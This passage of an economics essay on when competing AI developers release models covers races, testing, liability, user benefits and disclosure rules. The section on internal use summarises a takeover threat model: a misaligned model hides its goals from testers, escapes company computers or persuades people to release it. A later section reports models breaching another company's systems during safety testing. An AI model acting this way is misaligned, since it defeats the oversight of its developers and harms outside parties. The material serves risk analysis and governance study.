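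The same thing can happen in the example with β = 0.95. When the risk is just below 1.30%, both developers release early and each expects a payoff of 0.34, but when it is just above 1.30%, each expects 0.43 if both wait. The slightly higher risk benefits both developers because neither can gain by releasing alone anymore.

Choi and colleagues assume that k is above one half, but being first can be a disadvantage. Hoppe cites research on 50 product markets in which latecomers did better than pioneers on average and almost half of the pioneers failed. Margaria (2020) shows in *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game* that the game becomes a war of attrition when the second firm to invest has the advantage, whatever the correlation between the firms' projects. In the AI example, a k below one half puts the crossing point above 1, so even perfect tests would not lead to a race.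 With k = 0.4 and perfect tests, early release raises joint profit when the risk is below 0.99%, but no developer goes first when the risk is above 0.89%.

Developers can also wait for a reason unrelated to evidence. If a rival releases first and fails, it leaves the market, and the developer that waited gets all the customers. In the version with L and δ equal to 1, this motive can cause too little early release even when the models are unrelated, if being first brings little advantage. The motive is strong in that version because the rival fails more than half the time, but it is negligible when the risk of failure is 1% or 2%.

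### Whether more similar models make the error worse

Choi and colleagues find that higher correlation generally makes whichever error prevails more likely. In the regime with too much early release, it not only strengthens the motive to be first, as in the race with perfect tests, but also lowers the joint value of releasing both models, because the second release reveals less. In the regime with too little, a rival's result says more about a developer's own model, which strengthens the reason to wait. (There is an exception. If the joint value of early release falls far enough, waiting becomes the right choice and the error disappears.)

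The first part of this finding depends on the size of the loss. With δ = 1, the profit formulas imply that correlation lowers the joint value of early release only if βL is less than 1. This is always so when L is 1, but with L = 100 it is true only if the tests catch fewer than 1% of unsafe models. The same formulas give these thresholds for L = 100 and k = 0.75:

| Correlation (ρ) | Early release raises joint profit (β = 0.75) | Developer releases even if its rival waits (β = 0.75) | Early release raises joint profit (β = 0.95) | Developer releases even if its rival waits (β = 0.95) |
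|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.32% | below 1.41% | below 1.04% | below 1.26% |
| 0.5 | below 1.51% | below 1.49% | below 1.07% | below 1.28% |
| 1 | below 1.75% | below 1.57% | below 1.10% | below 1.30% |

When β is 0.75, there is slightly too much early release if the models are unrelated and too little if they are identical. When β is 0.95, there is too much early release at every level of correlation, but over a slightly narrower range of risks as the models become more alike. So when the loss is large, correlation makes developers more cautious unless the tests are almost perfect.

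Correlation makes waiting more dangerous for the pair. If both models are unsafe, both tests must catch the fault to prevent a failure; otherwise the pair loses the full L. If only one model is unsafe, only its test has to catch the fault. Even if that test misses it, the loss is half as large because the unsafe model has only half the market.

Much also depends on the assumption that harm is proportional to market share. Under this assumption, two unsafe AI models released together do no more harm than one released alone, because each reaches half as many users. This is why Choi and colleagues find that one early release is never better than two for joint profit or for society. If an unsafe model did the same damage however few people used it, a second release would add to the danger whenever the two models differed, and a single early release could be best.

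### Why better tests have mixed effects

Better tests can remove either error or create one. Suppose the models are perfectly correlated and the risk is 1.3%. Tests that catch fewer than 87% of unsafe models are so imprecise that early release is best for the pair, and both developers release early. If tests catch between 87% and 95%, the pair would do better to wait, but both developers still release early. Above 95%, a developer no longer gains by releasing alone, so both can wait if each trusts the other to wait.

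When β improves from 0.80 to 0.90 in this example, neither developer holds its model back for testing, so each still expects a profit of 0.34. The early release that was sensible at 0.80 is a mistake at 0.90.

At a risk of 1.65%, the developers release too little only if the tests catch between 70% and 77% of unsafe models. If the tests catch fewer, one developer releases early, and if they catch more, waiting is best for both. At a risk of 1.1%, early release becomes a mistake once β exceeds about 0.95, and even perfect tests would not stop the race.

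A rival's release can also make a developer more willing to release if the developer's own test is so precise that the developer would ignore the rival's result. Waiting then brings no useful evidence from the rival, while releasing at the same time as the rival halves the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues find that races driven by FOMO can occur even between unrelated models. Their main results exclude such races and so understate how often developers may release too much.

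The main model also assumes that competition divides profits without reducing them. In an extension, the two firms compete on price, so each earns less per customer when both are in the market. With L and δ equal to 1, a small price cut reduces the joint reward for early release faster than the reward for going first alone. This widens the range in which a race is the only outcome, but has mixed effects on the range in which developers release too little.

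### When society's interest differs from the developers'

By the social benchmark, the total benefit S replaces the developers' profit of 1, and the total harm D replaces their loss L. With ρ = δ = 1, early release makes everyone together better off than waiting if

(1 − λ)S − λβ²D > 0, or λ < S/(S + β²D).

The harm is multiplied by β² because waiting prevents it only when both tests catch the fault. Otherwise, the failure comes one period later.

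In the earlier case, β is 0.75, the risk is 1.65% and both developers wait although an early release would raise their joint profit. Suppose S is 4. If a failure does total harm of 200, the social threshold is 3.43%, so society would also prefer an early release, and the developers' free-riding on each other leaves the public worse off by an expected 2.08. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold is 0.71%, and the same free-riding leaves the public better off by an expected 5.35. Free-riding benefits the public when the harm exceeds about 424.

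Waiting to test the models reduces the expected social loss but doesn't eliminate it. With a harm of 1,000, the expected loss is 8.63 if the developers release early and 3.28 if they wait, test and release whatever passes. The public would be better off if neither developer released its model, but both expect to profit from releasing a model that passes.

This also explains why a larger catastrophe can be a reason to release earlier. Choi and colleagues show that when D is very large, society should prefer waiting to early release unless the weight of the future exceeds a limit. With perfectly correlated models, the limit is 1/(1 − β²), or about 2.3 when β is 0.75 and 10.3 when β is 0.95. Above it, society should prefer early release because a fault that slips past the tests would do even more damage later. But this assumes that the developers will release a model that passes its test. A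 regulator that could also forbid the second-period release would have no reason to risk the catastrophe earlier.

If each developer's share of the harm matches its share of the benefit, so that D/L equals S, the social threshold is the same as the joint-profit threshold. Competing developers can still make either error, because each considers only its own profit. So making developers pay for the right share of the harm would not be enough to correct their release dates.

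### When a lone pioneer is too ready to release

The example with separate markets gives a simpler rule that combines three of the effects: free evidence, benefits to users and harm to others. As before, N developers have models that are either all safe or all unsafe, and there is no testing. If one of them releases first and its model is safe, society gains S in the first period and, once every developer has released, NS in the second. The release is worth making if

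(1 − λ)S(1 + Nδ) − λD > 0, or λ/(1 − λ) < S(1 + Nδ)/D.

The pioneer, like a lone developer, releases if

λ/(1 − λ) < (1 + δ)/L.

The pioneer is too ready to release if its own limit is higher than society's, which means that

D/L > S(1 + Nδ)/(1 + δ).

The left-hand side is the total harm as a multiple of the pioneer's own loss. On the right, S stands for the benefits that users and others get from a safe model, and (1 + Nδ)/(1 + δ) accounts for the free evidence that the pioneer gives its rivals. With S = 4 and δ = 1, the turning point for two developers is a total harm of 6 times the pioneer's own loss. This compares with the 4 times found earlier for a lone developer and the 22 times for ten. Below the turning point, the pioneer decides against some releases that would benefit society.

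The rule also covers harm to other developers. With two developers and nobody else to consider, S is 1 and D is L + H, where H is the rival's loss from the pioneer's failure. The rule then reduces to H/L > δ/(1 + δ), the turning point found earlier for a failure that hurts the whole industry.

It leaves out rivalry and testing, which both matter. In the shared market of Choi and colleagues, with ρ = δ = 1, a developer whose rival waits is too ready to release early if

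D/L > S(1 + β²)/[β²(2k + 1)].

With S = 4 and k = 0.75, the turning point is 4.4 when β is 0.75 and 3.4 when β is 0.95, compared with 6 for two developers in separate markets without tests. A developer that can take customers from its rival has a stronger reason to release, and society needs an early release less if tests can find the fault. For both reasons, it takes less harm to others to make the developers too reckless.

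The rule also treats a failure as a one-time loss, after which everyone carries on as before. An irreversible catastrophe could destroy much of what people would otherwise have enjoyed in later periods, and D would have to include all of that loss. The pioneer can lose only what the company and its owners have, so D/L could then be far higher than any plausible value of the right-hand side.

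## Forgone benefits and the case that release is too slow

Most examples so far have set S at 4, where S is the total benefit of a safe model divided by the developer's own profit. If S is much higher, developers turn down many releases that would be good for the public. People who think release is too slow also argue that fear of lawsuits keeps useful products off the market and that delay can do great harm, perhaps even cause deaths.

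### How much of the benefit developers capture

Innovators usually keep very little of what their inventions are worth. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. A share of 3% means S is about 33.

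Brynjolfsson and colleagues made their own estimate of what AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are worth to users. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. The answers imply that the average user would want $124.50. Across 115 million adult users, this comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Leading AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14.2 billion in 2025, so the total gain to users and companies was about 13 times that revenue.

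The ratio of surplus to revenue was similar in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes estimates of $97 billion in surplus and $7 billion in US revenue, a ratio of about 15. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the yearly surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

S could be higher than 13, because a company's profit is smaller than its revenue and because the $14.2 billion includes sales outside the United States. But the surplus depends heavily on a minority of users. The median user would accept about $11 to give up AI tools for a month, while 12% of users refused even $500. If everyone valued the tools as the median user does, the yearly surplus would be only $16 billion. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost access.

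A bigger problem is that the survey measured the value of having any AI tools at all, whereas a developer decides whether to release one more model. Other things being equal, users of several tools did not value AI more than users of one, and ChatGPT users did not value it differently than Claude or Gemini users did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. Suppose a new model earns its developer 1 per period, with 0.8 of that coming from rivals' customers, and users gain 0.5 over what they already had. The total benefit is then 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7, so S is below 1 and the developer has too much reason to release.

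S should be highest when a model can do something useful that no available model can. Developers also know least about the risks of such a model, so the releases that would benefit the public most may be the hardest to judge.

### How much of the harm developers should pay for

A developer that receives only part of the benefit will be too cautious if it has to pay for all of the harm. As the opening example showed, a lone developer's threshold matches society's only when D/L equals S. The loss that it should bear is therefore

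L = D/S.

A developer's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefit, so a developer that captures one-thirteenth of the benefit should bear one-thirteenth of the harm. Choi and colleagues show that this rule still holds when the developer can delay release to run a test.

Suppose that S is 13, δ is 1 and a failure does total harm of 1,300. Under the rule, the developer should bear a loss of 100 if the model fails, so it will release at any risk below 1.96%, which is also the social threshold. If it has to pay the full 1,300, it will release only below 0.15%. At a risk of 1%, the public would gain an expected 12.7 from a release, but a developer liable for the full 1,300 would expect to lose 11.0 and would shelve the model.

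No company can lose more than it has, however. If the most that this developer can lose is 100, full liability has the following effects:

| Total harm (D) | Release is good for everyone together | Developer releases if it can pay any sum | Developer releases if it can lose at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 20.6% | below 1.96% | below 1.96% |
| 500 | below 4.94% | below 0.40% | below 1.96% |
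| 1,300 | below 1.96% | below 0.15% | below 1.96% |
| 10,000 | below 0.26% | below 0.02% | below 1.96% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.003% | below 0.0002% | below 1.96% |

A developer that can go bankrupt is too cautious about moderate accidents and too reckless about catastrophes. It becomes too reckless when the harm exceeds S times the most it can lose. If a period is a year and the developer earns $1 billion a year, the most it can lose is $100 billion, and it becomes too reckless about harms above $1.3 trillion. A legal cap on damages has the same effect, except that the law sets the most the developer can lose.

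Setting L at D/S gets the release decision right, but it also makes the developer spend far too little on making its model safer. Choi and colleagues leave this spending out of their model. If the harm is 1,300, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 1.33 to society. To a developer that will release its model anyway, the same reduction is worth 1.30 under full liability but only 0.10 if L is 100.

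Victims would also receive only about 8 cents for each dollar of harm unless somebody else compensated them. In principle, a government could keep full liability and pay the developer a subsidy of S − 1 for every period in which its model proved safe. The developer's payoff would then equal society's, so the developer would release and spend on safety as it should. But with S at 13, the subsidy would be 12 times the developer's profit, and the government would have to know S.

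### What liability did to medical implants

Liability can keep useful products off the market even when the company being sued did not design them, as happened with medical implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Its implants had started to break up inside patients. Because Vitek could not pay, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant.

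DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. Assuming earnings of $4,000, supplying Vitek would have been worthwhile only if the chance of such litigation was below one in 10,000. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, excluding jaw and breast implants, the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.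 Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without accounting for any benefit of having fewer failures.

They expect the same could happen in AI, where start-ups build products on large companies' technology and may go bankrupt if sued. A developer that fears such lawsuits can still release its model but forbid risky uses such as medical advice, much as DuPont kept supplying other industries. The lost benefits would then come mostly from those uses.

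Implants are an unusual case, though. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, which found that higher liability was associated with more research spending or more patents on average. One reason is that liability makes safer designs more valuable. Liability had such a severe effect on implants because the suppliers earned so little from them. A developer that earns most of its income from its AI models has much more to lose by withdrawing.

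*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by Galasso and Luo, bears more directly on release. It finds that lawsuits made medical device companies, including those that had not been sued, less likely to introduce new products in the affected categories, but did not slow their patenting. Liability may therefore delay release without delaying development, which could matter a great deal if AI models are dangerous before release.

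### What a delay costs

The survey of AI users allows a rough estimate of what users lose when a developer holds a model back. The average monthly value per user rose by $26.50 between July 2025 and March 2026. If a single release had brought the whole increase, holding it back for a month would have cost American users about $3.1 billion. The delay would still have been worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. The estimate leaves out users elsewhere, businesses and scientific research, but it also overstates the benefit of a single release by crediting it with eight months of progress by all developers.

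The benefits at stake would be much larger if AI transformed the economy. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much risk of human extinction society should accept in return for fast growth. In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a probability h of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of using AI is worthwhile if

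hv < g.

In the United States, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If h is 1%, the left side is 6%, so society should use AI. If h is 2%, the left side is 12%, and society should not use it at all.

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption, so v rises. When h is 1%, society should stop once v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should continue for 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the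 total risk is 4%.

In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once, and society either uses AI or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest risk of extinction that society should accept is then:

| What AI brings | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
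| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 26.9% |

The second row shows why curvature matters so much. When γ is 2, well-being cannot exceed 7 on Jones's scale, and people today are already at 6. Unlimited wealth therefore adds only one-seventh of the maximum, and ordinary growth would eventually bring half of that gain anyway, after allowing for the delay. The remaining one-fourteenth, or 7.1%, is the acceptable risk. The limit does not apply to gains from longer lives, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than unlimited consumption does.

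Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so these figures do not show that developers should hurry. Suppose the risk is 10%, γ is 2, and AI would bring unlimited consumption and halve the death rate. Society should then use AI if the only alternative is to give it up for good. But Jones's formulas imply that society should wait a year if waiting would lower the risk below 9.5%. Jones also says it may be best to delay AI while its risk is still falling.

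Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same danger either way. Many people would consider extinction much worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Giving future people more weight in the model, through a lower discount rate, can either reduce or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would also live longer. That increase again assumes that society would never get those longer lives if it turned AI down now.

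### Who loses while everyone waits

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people alive today, compares launching now with launching later. To see how much the chance to wait matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,000 with it. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them a longer expected life as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 96%.

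If they can wait, a much smaller risk is enough to justify a delay. Suppose the risk is 10% today, safety research lowers the remaining risk by 20% a year, and 0.8% of people die each year. Waiting helps as long as the yearly fall in risk outweighs the lives lost to the delay. The best launch date is then a little under five years away, when the risk has dropped to about 3.5%. If research lowered the risk by only 5% a year, launching immediately would be best.

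Now suppose that future generations have 99 times as much at stake as everyone alive today and lose nothing from a delay. If research lowers the risk by 20% a year, the best date moves to about 26 years from now, when the risk is 0.03%. Somebody who cares only about people alive today and somebody who also cares about future people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still favor dates two decades apart.

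The argument for the earlier date also assumes that superintelligence would greatly extend life and that people would value their thousandth year as much as their next one. If they valued later years less, deaths during a delay would be a smaller loss, which would justify a longer wait.

Jones and Bostrom both describe what society should want. To show that developers are too cautious, one would also have to show that they refuse risks that society should accept. The lone developer in the opening example stops at a risk of 1.96%. If AI brought growth of 10% a year and didn't change the death rate, Jones's limit would be 4.9% for γ = 2, so this developer would be too cautious, and 1.9% for γ = 3, so the developer would be almost exactly right. If AI also halved the death rate, the developer would be far too cautious in both cases.

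### Holding back release while internal use continues

So far, the case for earlier release has been that delay wastes benefits. In July 2026, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argued that delay can also increase the danger. Anthropic had begun using its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February and had not released it publicly four months later. The US government had used export controls to delay the release of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and had restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

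The argument starts with a developer using its newest model internally to build a more capable one, then using that one to build the next. If a model with harmful goals takes over this research, it can give its successors the same goals. By the time one of them is capable of seizing power, it may be able to hide its goals from testers, escape from the company's computers or persuade people to release it. A safety check just before release would then come too late.

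Meanwhile, the delay keeps everyone outside the company further behind. Governments and the public underestimate what AI can do, outside researchers cannot study the best models, and only a few people can use them. Sharing a model with selected partners avoids some of these problems, but the author thinks it loses most of the benefits of a public release. The post therefore recommends delaying release only if the developer also slows development and internal use. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the author would prefer that developers release it before using it for that purpose.

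As AI research speeds up, the same delay in release can leave the public further behind. Suppose a developer's models double in capability every four months, and it holds each model back for four months. The public then has a model half as capable as the developer's best. If research sped up so that capability doubled every month, the same delay would leave the public with a model one-sixteenth as capable.

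The author grants that holding back the first models that could help someone make a biological weapon probably lowers the risk in the short term, because defenders have time to prepare. But if a large jump in the capability of public models follows later, people may be less ready for it than they would have been for a series of small steps. The author does not think that a model like Mythos poses much risk of global catastrophe, so the benefits of holding it back seem small.

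Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it for research or train their own models on its outputs. This speeds up the whole field and narrows the leading developer's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Developers can try to block such use, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a model useful for ordinary programming is probably also useful for building AI.

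Delaying release may also be a first step towards delaying development. The author accepts this as a reason for such policies but wants supporters to say so openly. One reply in the comments was that development and internal use should be delayed too. Another was a guess that internal models pose a much greater danger of takeover than released ones. If that is right, a policy aimed only at release would leave most of that danger in place, and releasing models sooner would not remove it either.

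The post shows that release can be too slow relative to internal progress, which is different from being too slow overall. The gap the author fears widens when a company keeps using a model internally while its lawyers worry about lawsuits, but not when the company stops internal use while it tests the model. The author suspects that liability would widen the gap, since internal use causes no direct harm that anyone could sue over. Galasso and Luo's finding that lawsuits delayed new medical devices but not patents fits this suspicion, although medical devices, unlike AI models, do not help to design their successors.

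### Whether a monopolist would be equally slow

Much of this caution would exist without competition. A monopolist also fails to capture all the benefits of its model, so full liability would make it too cautious as well. DuPont, for example, left the implant market for reasons other than waiting for another supplier to go first.

A monopolist can even be slower than a newcomer, because its new model partly replaces its existing sales. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a new model would earn 1 per period and the monopolist's existing model earns 0.7. The new model would add only 0.3 per period to the monopolist's profit, compared with 1 for a newcomer. With L = 100 and δ = 1, the newcomer releases if the risk is below 1.96%, and the monopolist only if it is below 0.59%.

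Other kinds of caution do come from competition. One is free-riding on a rival's release, which can occur even when liability is set at D/S. Lower prices are another, because they transfer part of the benefit from developers to users. In a standard textbook model, n companies sell the same product, each chooses how much to supply, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. With no running costs, the total benefit as a multiple of the companies' combined profit is

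S = 1 + n/2.

This ratio is 1.5 for a monopolist, 2 for two companies and 6 for ten. A monopolist should therefore bear two-thirds of the harm, but ten companies together should bear only a sixth. If the law instead made the ten companies pay for all of the harm, they would be much more cautious than the public would want if they acted together. If they acted separately, each might still release too early to take the others' customers.

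A developer may also hold a model back because rivals could use it to improve their own. Suppose that this help to rivals would cost the lone developer in the opening example 0.5 in later profits. Release then pays if

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL − 0.5 > 0,

and the threshold drops from 1.96% to 1.47%. The developer can still use the model for its own research while it waits. A monopolist would have no rivals to help, so it would have one less reason to let its internal models get so far ahead of its public ones.

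## What more disclosure would change

Governments could try to correct some of these errors by making developers share more of what they know. The effect would depend on whether developers had to share how a released model has turned out, what they learned before release, or how capable their newest models are.

### Failures after release

Take the two developers with separate markets again, at a risk of 1.5%. If neither can learn anything from the other, each decides as a lone developer would, releases at once and expects 0.47. Now suppose that a law makes each developer report immediately whether its model has failed. Each would then rather let the other go first. In the equilibrium where both decide at random, each still expects 0.47, but the consequences for everyone else change:

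| | Developers share nothing | Developers report failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 such cases | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Periods of safe use per 100 such cases | 394 | 237 |

Reporting halves the number of failures because a follower avoids repeating one that it knows about. It also costs users 157 periods of safe use, because developers now wait for each other. The developers are indifferent to this exchange, since they value a period of safe use at 1 and a failure at −100. The public values them at S and −D, so it gains from the law only if D is more than 100 times S. With S = 4, that means a harm of more than 400 per failure. (If the developers could agree on who goes first, the law would also raise their joint profit, and the public would gain from any harm above about 263.)

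A reporting law changes nothing at risks below 0.99%, where both developers release immediately anyway, or above 1.96%, where neither does. It also doesn't reward the pioneer, so ten developers facing a 5% risk would still wait for one another to release first unless the law made followers share the pioneer's losses.

Rivals can sometimes learn of a failure without a report. In this example, they can infer it when the developer withdraws the failed model. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* studies what happens when players can see whether others carry on but not their results. Two players take turns deciding whether to run a costly trial, which can succeed only if the risky option is good. A player that has succeeded always carries on, so carrying on suggests success. A player that has seen only failures can therefore run another trial to make the other player more hopeful,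 so that it runs one too.

Suppose that a trial costs 1, that a good option pays 10 in a fifth of trials, that the players initially think the option is equally likely to be good or bad, and that they discount payoffs by 10% per round. The paper's formulas imply that if the option is bad, players who publish their results give up after five trials, although seven would be best for them jointly. Players who keep their results private run between seven and fourteen trials in any pure-strategy equilibrium the paper considers reasonable, so publishing would make them experiment too little when they would otherwise have experimented enough or too much.

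That model is about good news, and AI developers mostly wait for bad news, so its numbers do not apply to them. But the comparison shows that a reporting law would add most where a developer can hide a fault and carry on, for example by quietly patching it after a near miss.

### Faults found in testing

Bobtcheff and colleagues ask what happens in their winner-takes-all race, where any fault is common to all the firms, if firms must publish the faults they find before launch. To match the running example, suppose a safe launch gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 100, so that a launch breaks even at a risk of 0.99%. The prior risk is 1.5%, and two developers keep testing. If there is a fault, each takes one period on average to find it.

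If every discovery becomes public immediately, the first launch comes after 0.21 periods without bad news, compared with no earlier than 0.42 periods if discoveries stay private. In both cases, the developer launches when the remaining risk is 0.99%, and 66% of unsafe models reach the market. Disclosure lets developers learn twice as fast, but competition makes them use all of the extra knowledge to launch sooner. If they cooperated, more disclosure would always help them.

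Disclosure here affects the public only by making launches earlier. With S = 4 and a harm of 200, each launch brings the public an expected gain of 1.98, so an earlier launch is better. With a harm of 1,000, each launch brings an expected loss of 5.94, so the public is better off if developers keep their discoveries private, which postpones the loss. Publishing faults found in tests therefore helps the public when the harm is below 400, whereas reporting failures after release helps when it is above 400.

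Firms can still respond to one another's bad news. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a study by Krieger (2021), which found that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival abandoned one based on similar technology, even though the rival's exit made them less likely to be beaten to market.

A developer that discloses voluntarily puts itself at a disadvantage. If one developer in the example publishes every fault it finds and the other publishes none, the silent one learns from both sets of tests and expects 0.34, while the open one expects 0. Some developers still publish bad results. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that Meta was the third major laboratory, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Such an incident may be hard to keep quiet, since the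 other company could notice it.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also model races in which the firm that comes second earns something. If it earns little and the firms differ in how much they disclose, a rule that raises disclosure equally for both lowers their combined profit, but the same rule raises that profit if the second firm earns enough. They therefore recommend making competition less winner-take-all before promoting disclosure. AI customers often use several models and adopt new ones quickly, so coming second probably pays reasonably well in today's market, which favours disclosure. That would change in a race to a system that made all later ones irrelevant, because the second firm would earn little.

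### Warnings that rivals doubt

A developer that finds a danger may want its rivals to know, so that they slow down too. But the rivals may suspect that it is only trying to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) studies two laboratories that each have a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

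Some invented numbers show how suspicion weakens a warning. Suppose the prior risk that a model is unsafe is 1.5%, and an alarm goes off for 90% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones. A rival that trusts the developer's warning of an alarm raises its estimate of the risk to 58%. If the rival thinks the developer would issue the same warning 30% of the time without an alarm, its estimate rises only to 4.4%. If the safety project is worth doing only when the risk is above 5%, the rival won't do it, even though the alarm did go off.

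According to the paper, developers who disclose evidence selectively to make a warning sound more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. But those rivals might soon have found the danger anyway, so the most credible warnings may also give the least advance notice.

An outside body could check the evidence instead. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a channel for alerting an independent group on loss of control to early signs that a model is working against its overseers. Such a group would have less reason to exaggerate than a competitor.

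Laboratories may also fail to act on warnings they believe. The early-warning paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories set too high a threshold for acting on risk because they fear losing their place in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a convincing warning even speeds up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Governments can reason similarly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

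### Harms that a company would rather not find

The discussion so far has assumed that developers already have information and choose whether to share it. Rules can also affect how hard they look for it. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The company's findings become public. The regulator can act only after the product is on the market. If the harm is known, the regulator either bans the product or fines the company and lets sales continue. While the harm is still unknown, the regulator can investigate or try to ban the product as a precaution.

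They find that rules that lead the regulator to decide efficiently leave the company with no reason to investigate. Suppose that a successful product earns 10, the chance of success equals the share of resources spent on development, and the chance of discovering the harm equals the share spent on investigation. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a discovery can only bring a fine, so the company doesn't investigate. If the regulator bans such products, the company needs evidence to sell anything, but a fine of 10 would take everything it earned. With a fine of 6, it would keep 4 and would do best to spend half of its resources on investigation.

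To get companies to investigate, the law must therefore accept some bad decisions later. It can keep fines low for products that are probably very harmful, or let the regulator ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small. AI developers could also have less reason to investigate if a law made them hand over what they knew and courts then used it against them.

In this model, competition reduces each company's effort to investigate, because resources spent on investigation make it less likely to win the market. The chance that at least one company discovers the harm can still rise. If a monopolist would spend 50% of its resources on investigation and each of two competitors only 30%, that chance is 50% under monopoly and 51% under competition. Competition is more likely to raise it when luck largely determines who wins, since a company then loses little by diverting resources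 to investigation.

Figueroa and colleagues conclude that, between companies and regulators, whoever can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating. When investigating is expensive for both, as in gene editing, they think the two should typically share the work. Frontier AI looks similar, because developers need their scarce researchers and computing power for new models, and regulators have few experts of their own.

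### How close the race is

A developer could also disclose how capable its models are, without saying anything about their safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this with a version of Armstrong and colleagues' race in which luck matters. Each of two states has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, which lowers its performance to x − s. State 1 wins with probability

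1/(1 + exp[−m(x₁ − s₁ − x₂ + s₂)]).

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. When m is low, the weaker state often wins by luck, and when m is high, a small lead almost guarantees victory. As before, s is also the probability that the winner's technology is safe, and e is enmity.

If the states know that they are equally capable, these payoffs imply that each chooses

s = 2/(me),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With e = 0.9 and states that know each other's capability, the probability of disaster is:

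| Gap in capability | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 4% |

States compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the weaker state gains little by reducing safety. If they learn they are level, they cut safety sharply, especially in a decisive race. If each knows only its own capability, a strong state is cautious and a weak one takes risks, regardless of the actual gap.

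Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure lowers the risk on average unless the race is very decisive. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, disclosure starts to raise the risk when m reaches about 6. If the better performer always wins and capabilities range from 0 to 3, disclosure raises the risk from 13% to 27%, according to their formulas. In that case, secrecy is dangerous only when both states are weak, which is less common than the two being close in capability.

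The paper illustrates both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production without showing the missiles. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented the build-up. But the satellite Sputnik, a public demonstration in 1957, started a race between close rivals. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret and did not provoke a race. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they show that both effects are plausible but not which is more common.

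The leading AI developers often overtake one another, so disclosure would probably reveal a close race. Revealing this would matter little if a small lead brings only a few more customers for a few months, but it would be dangerous if developers believed that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently.

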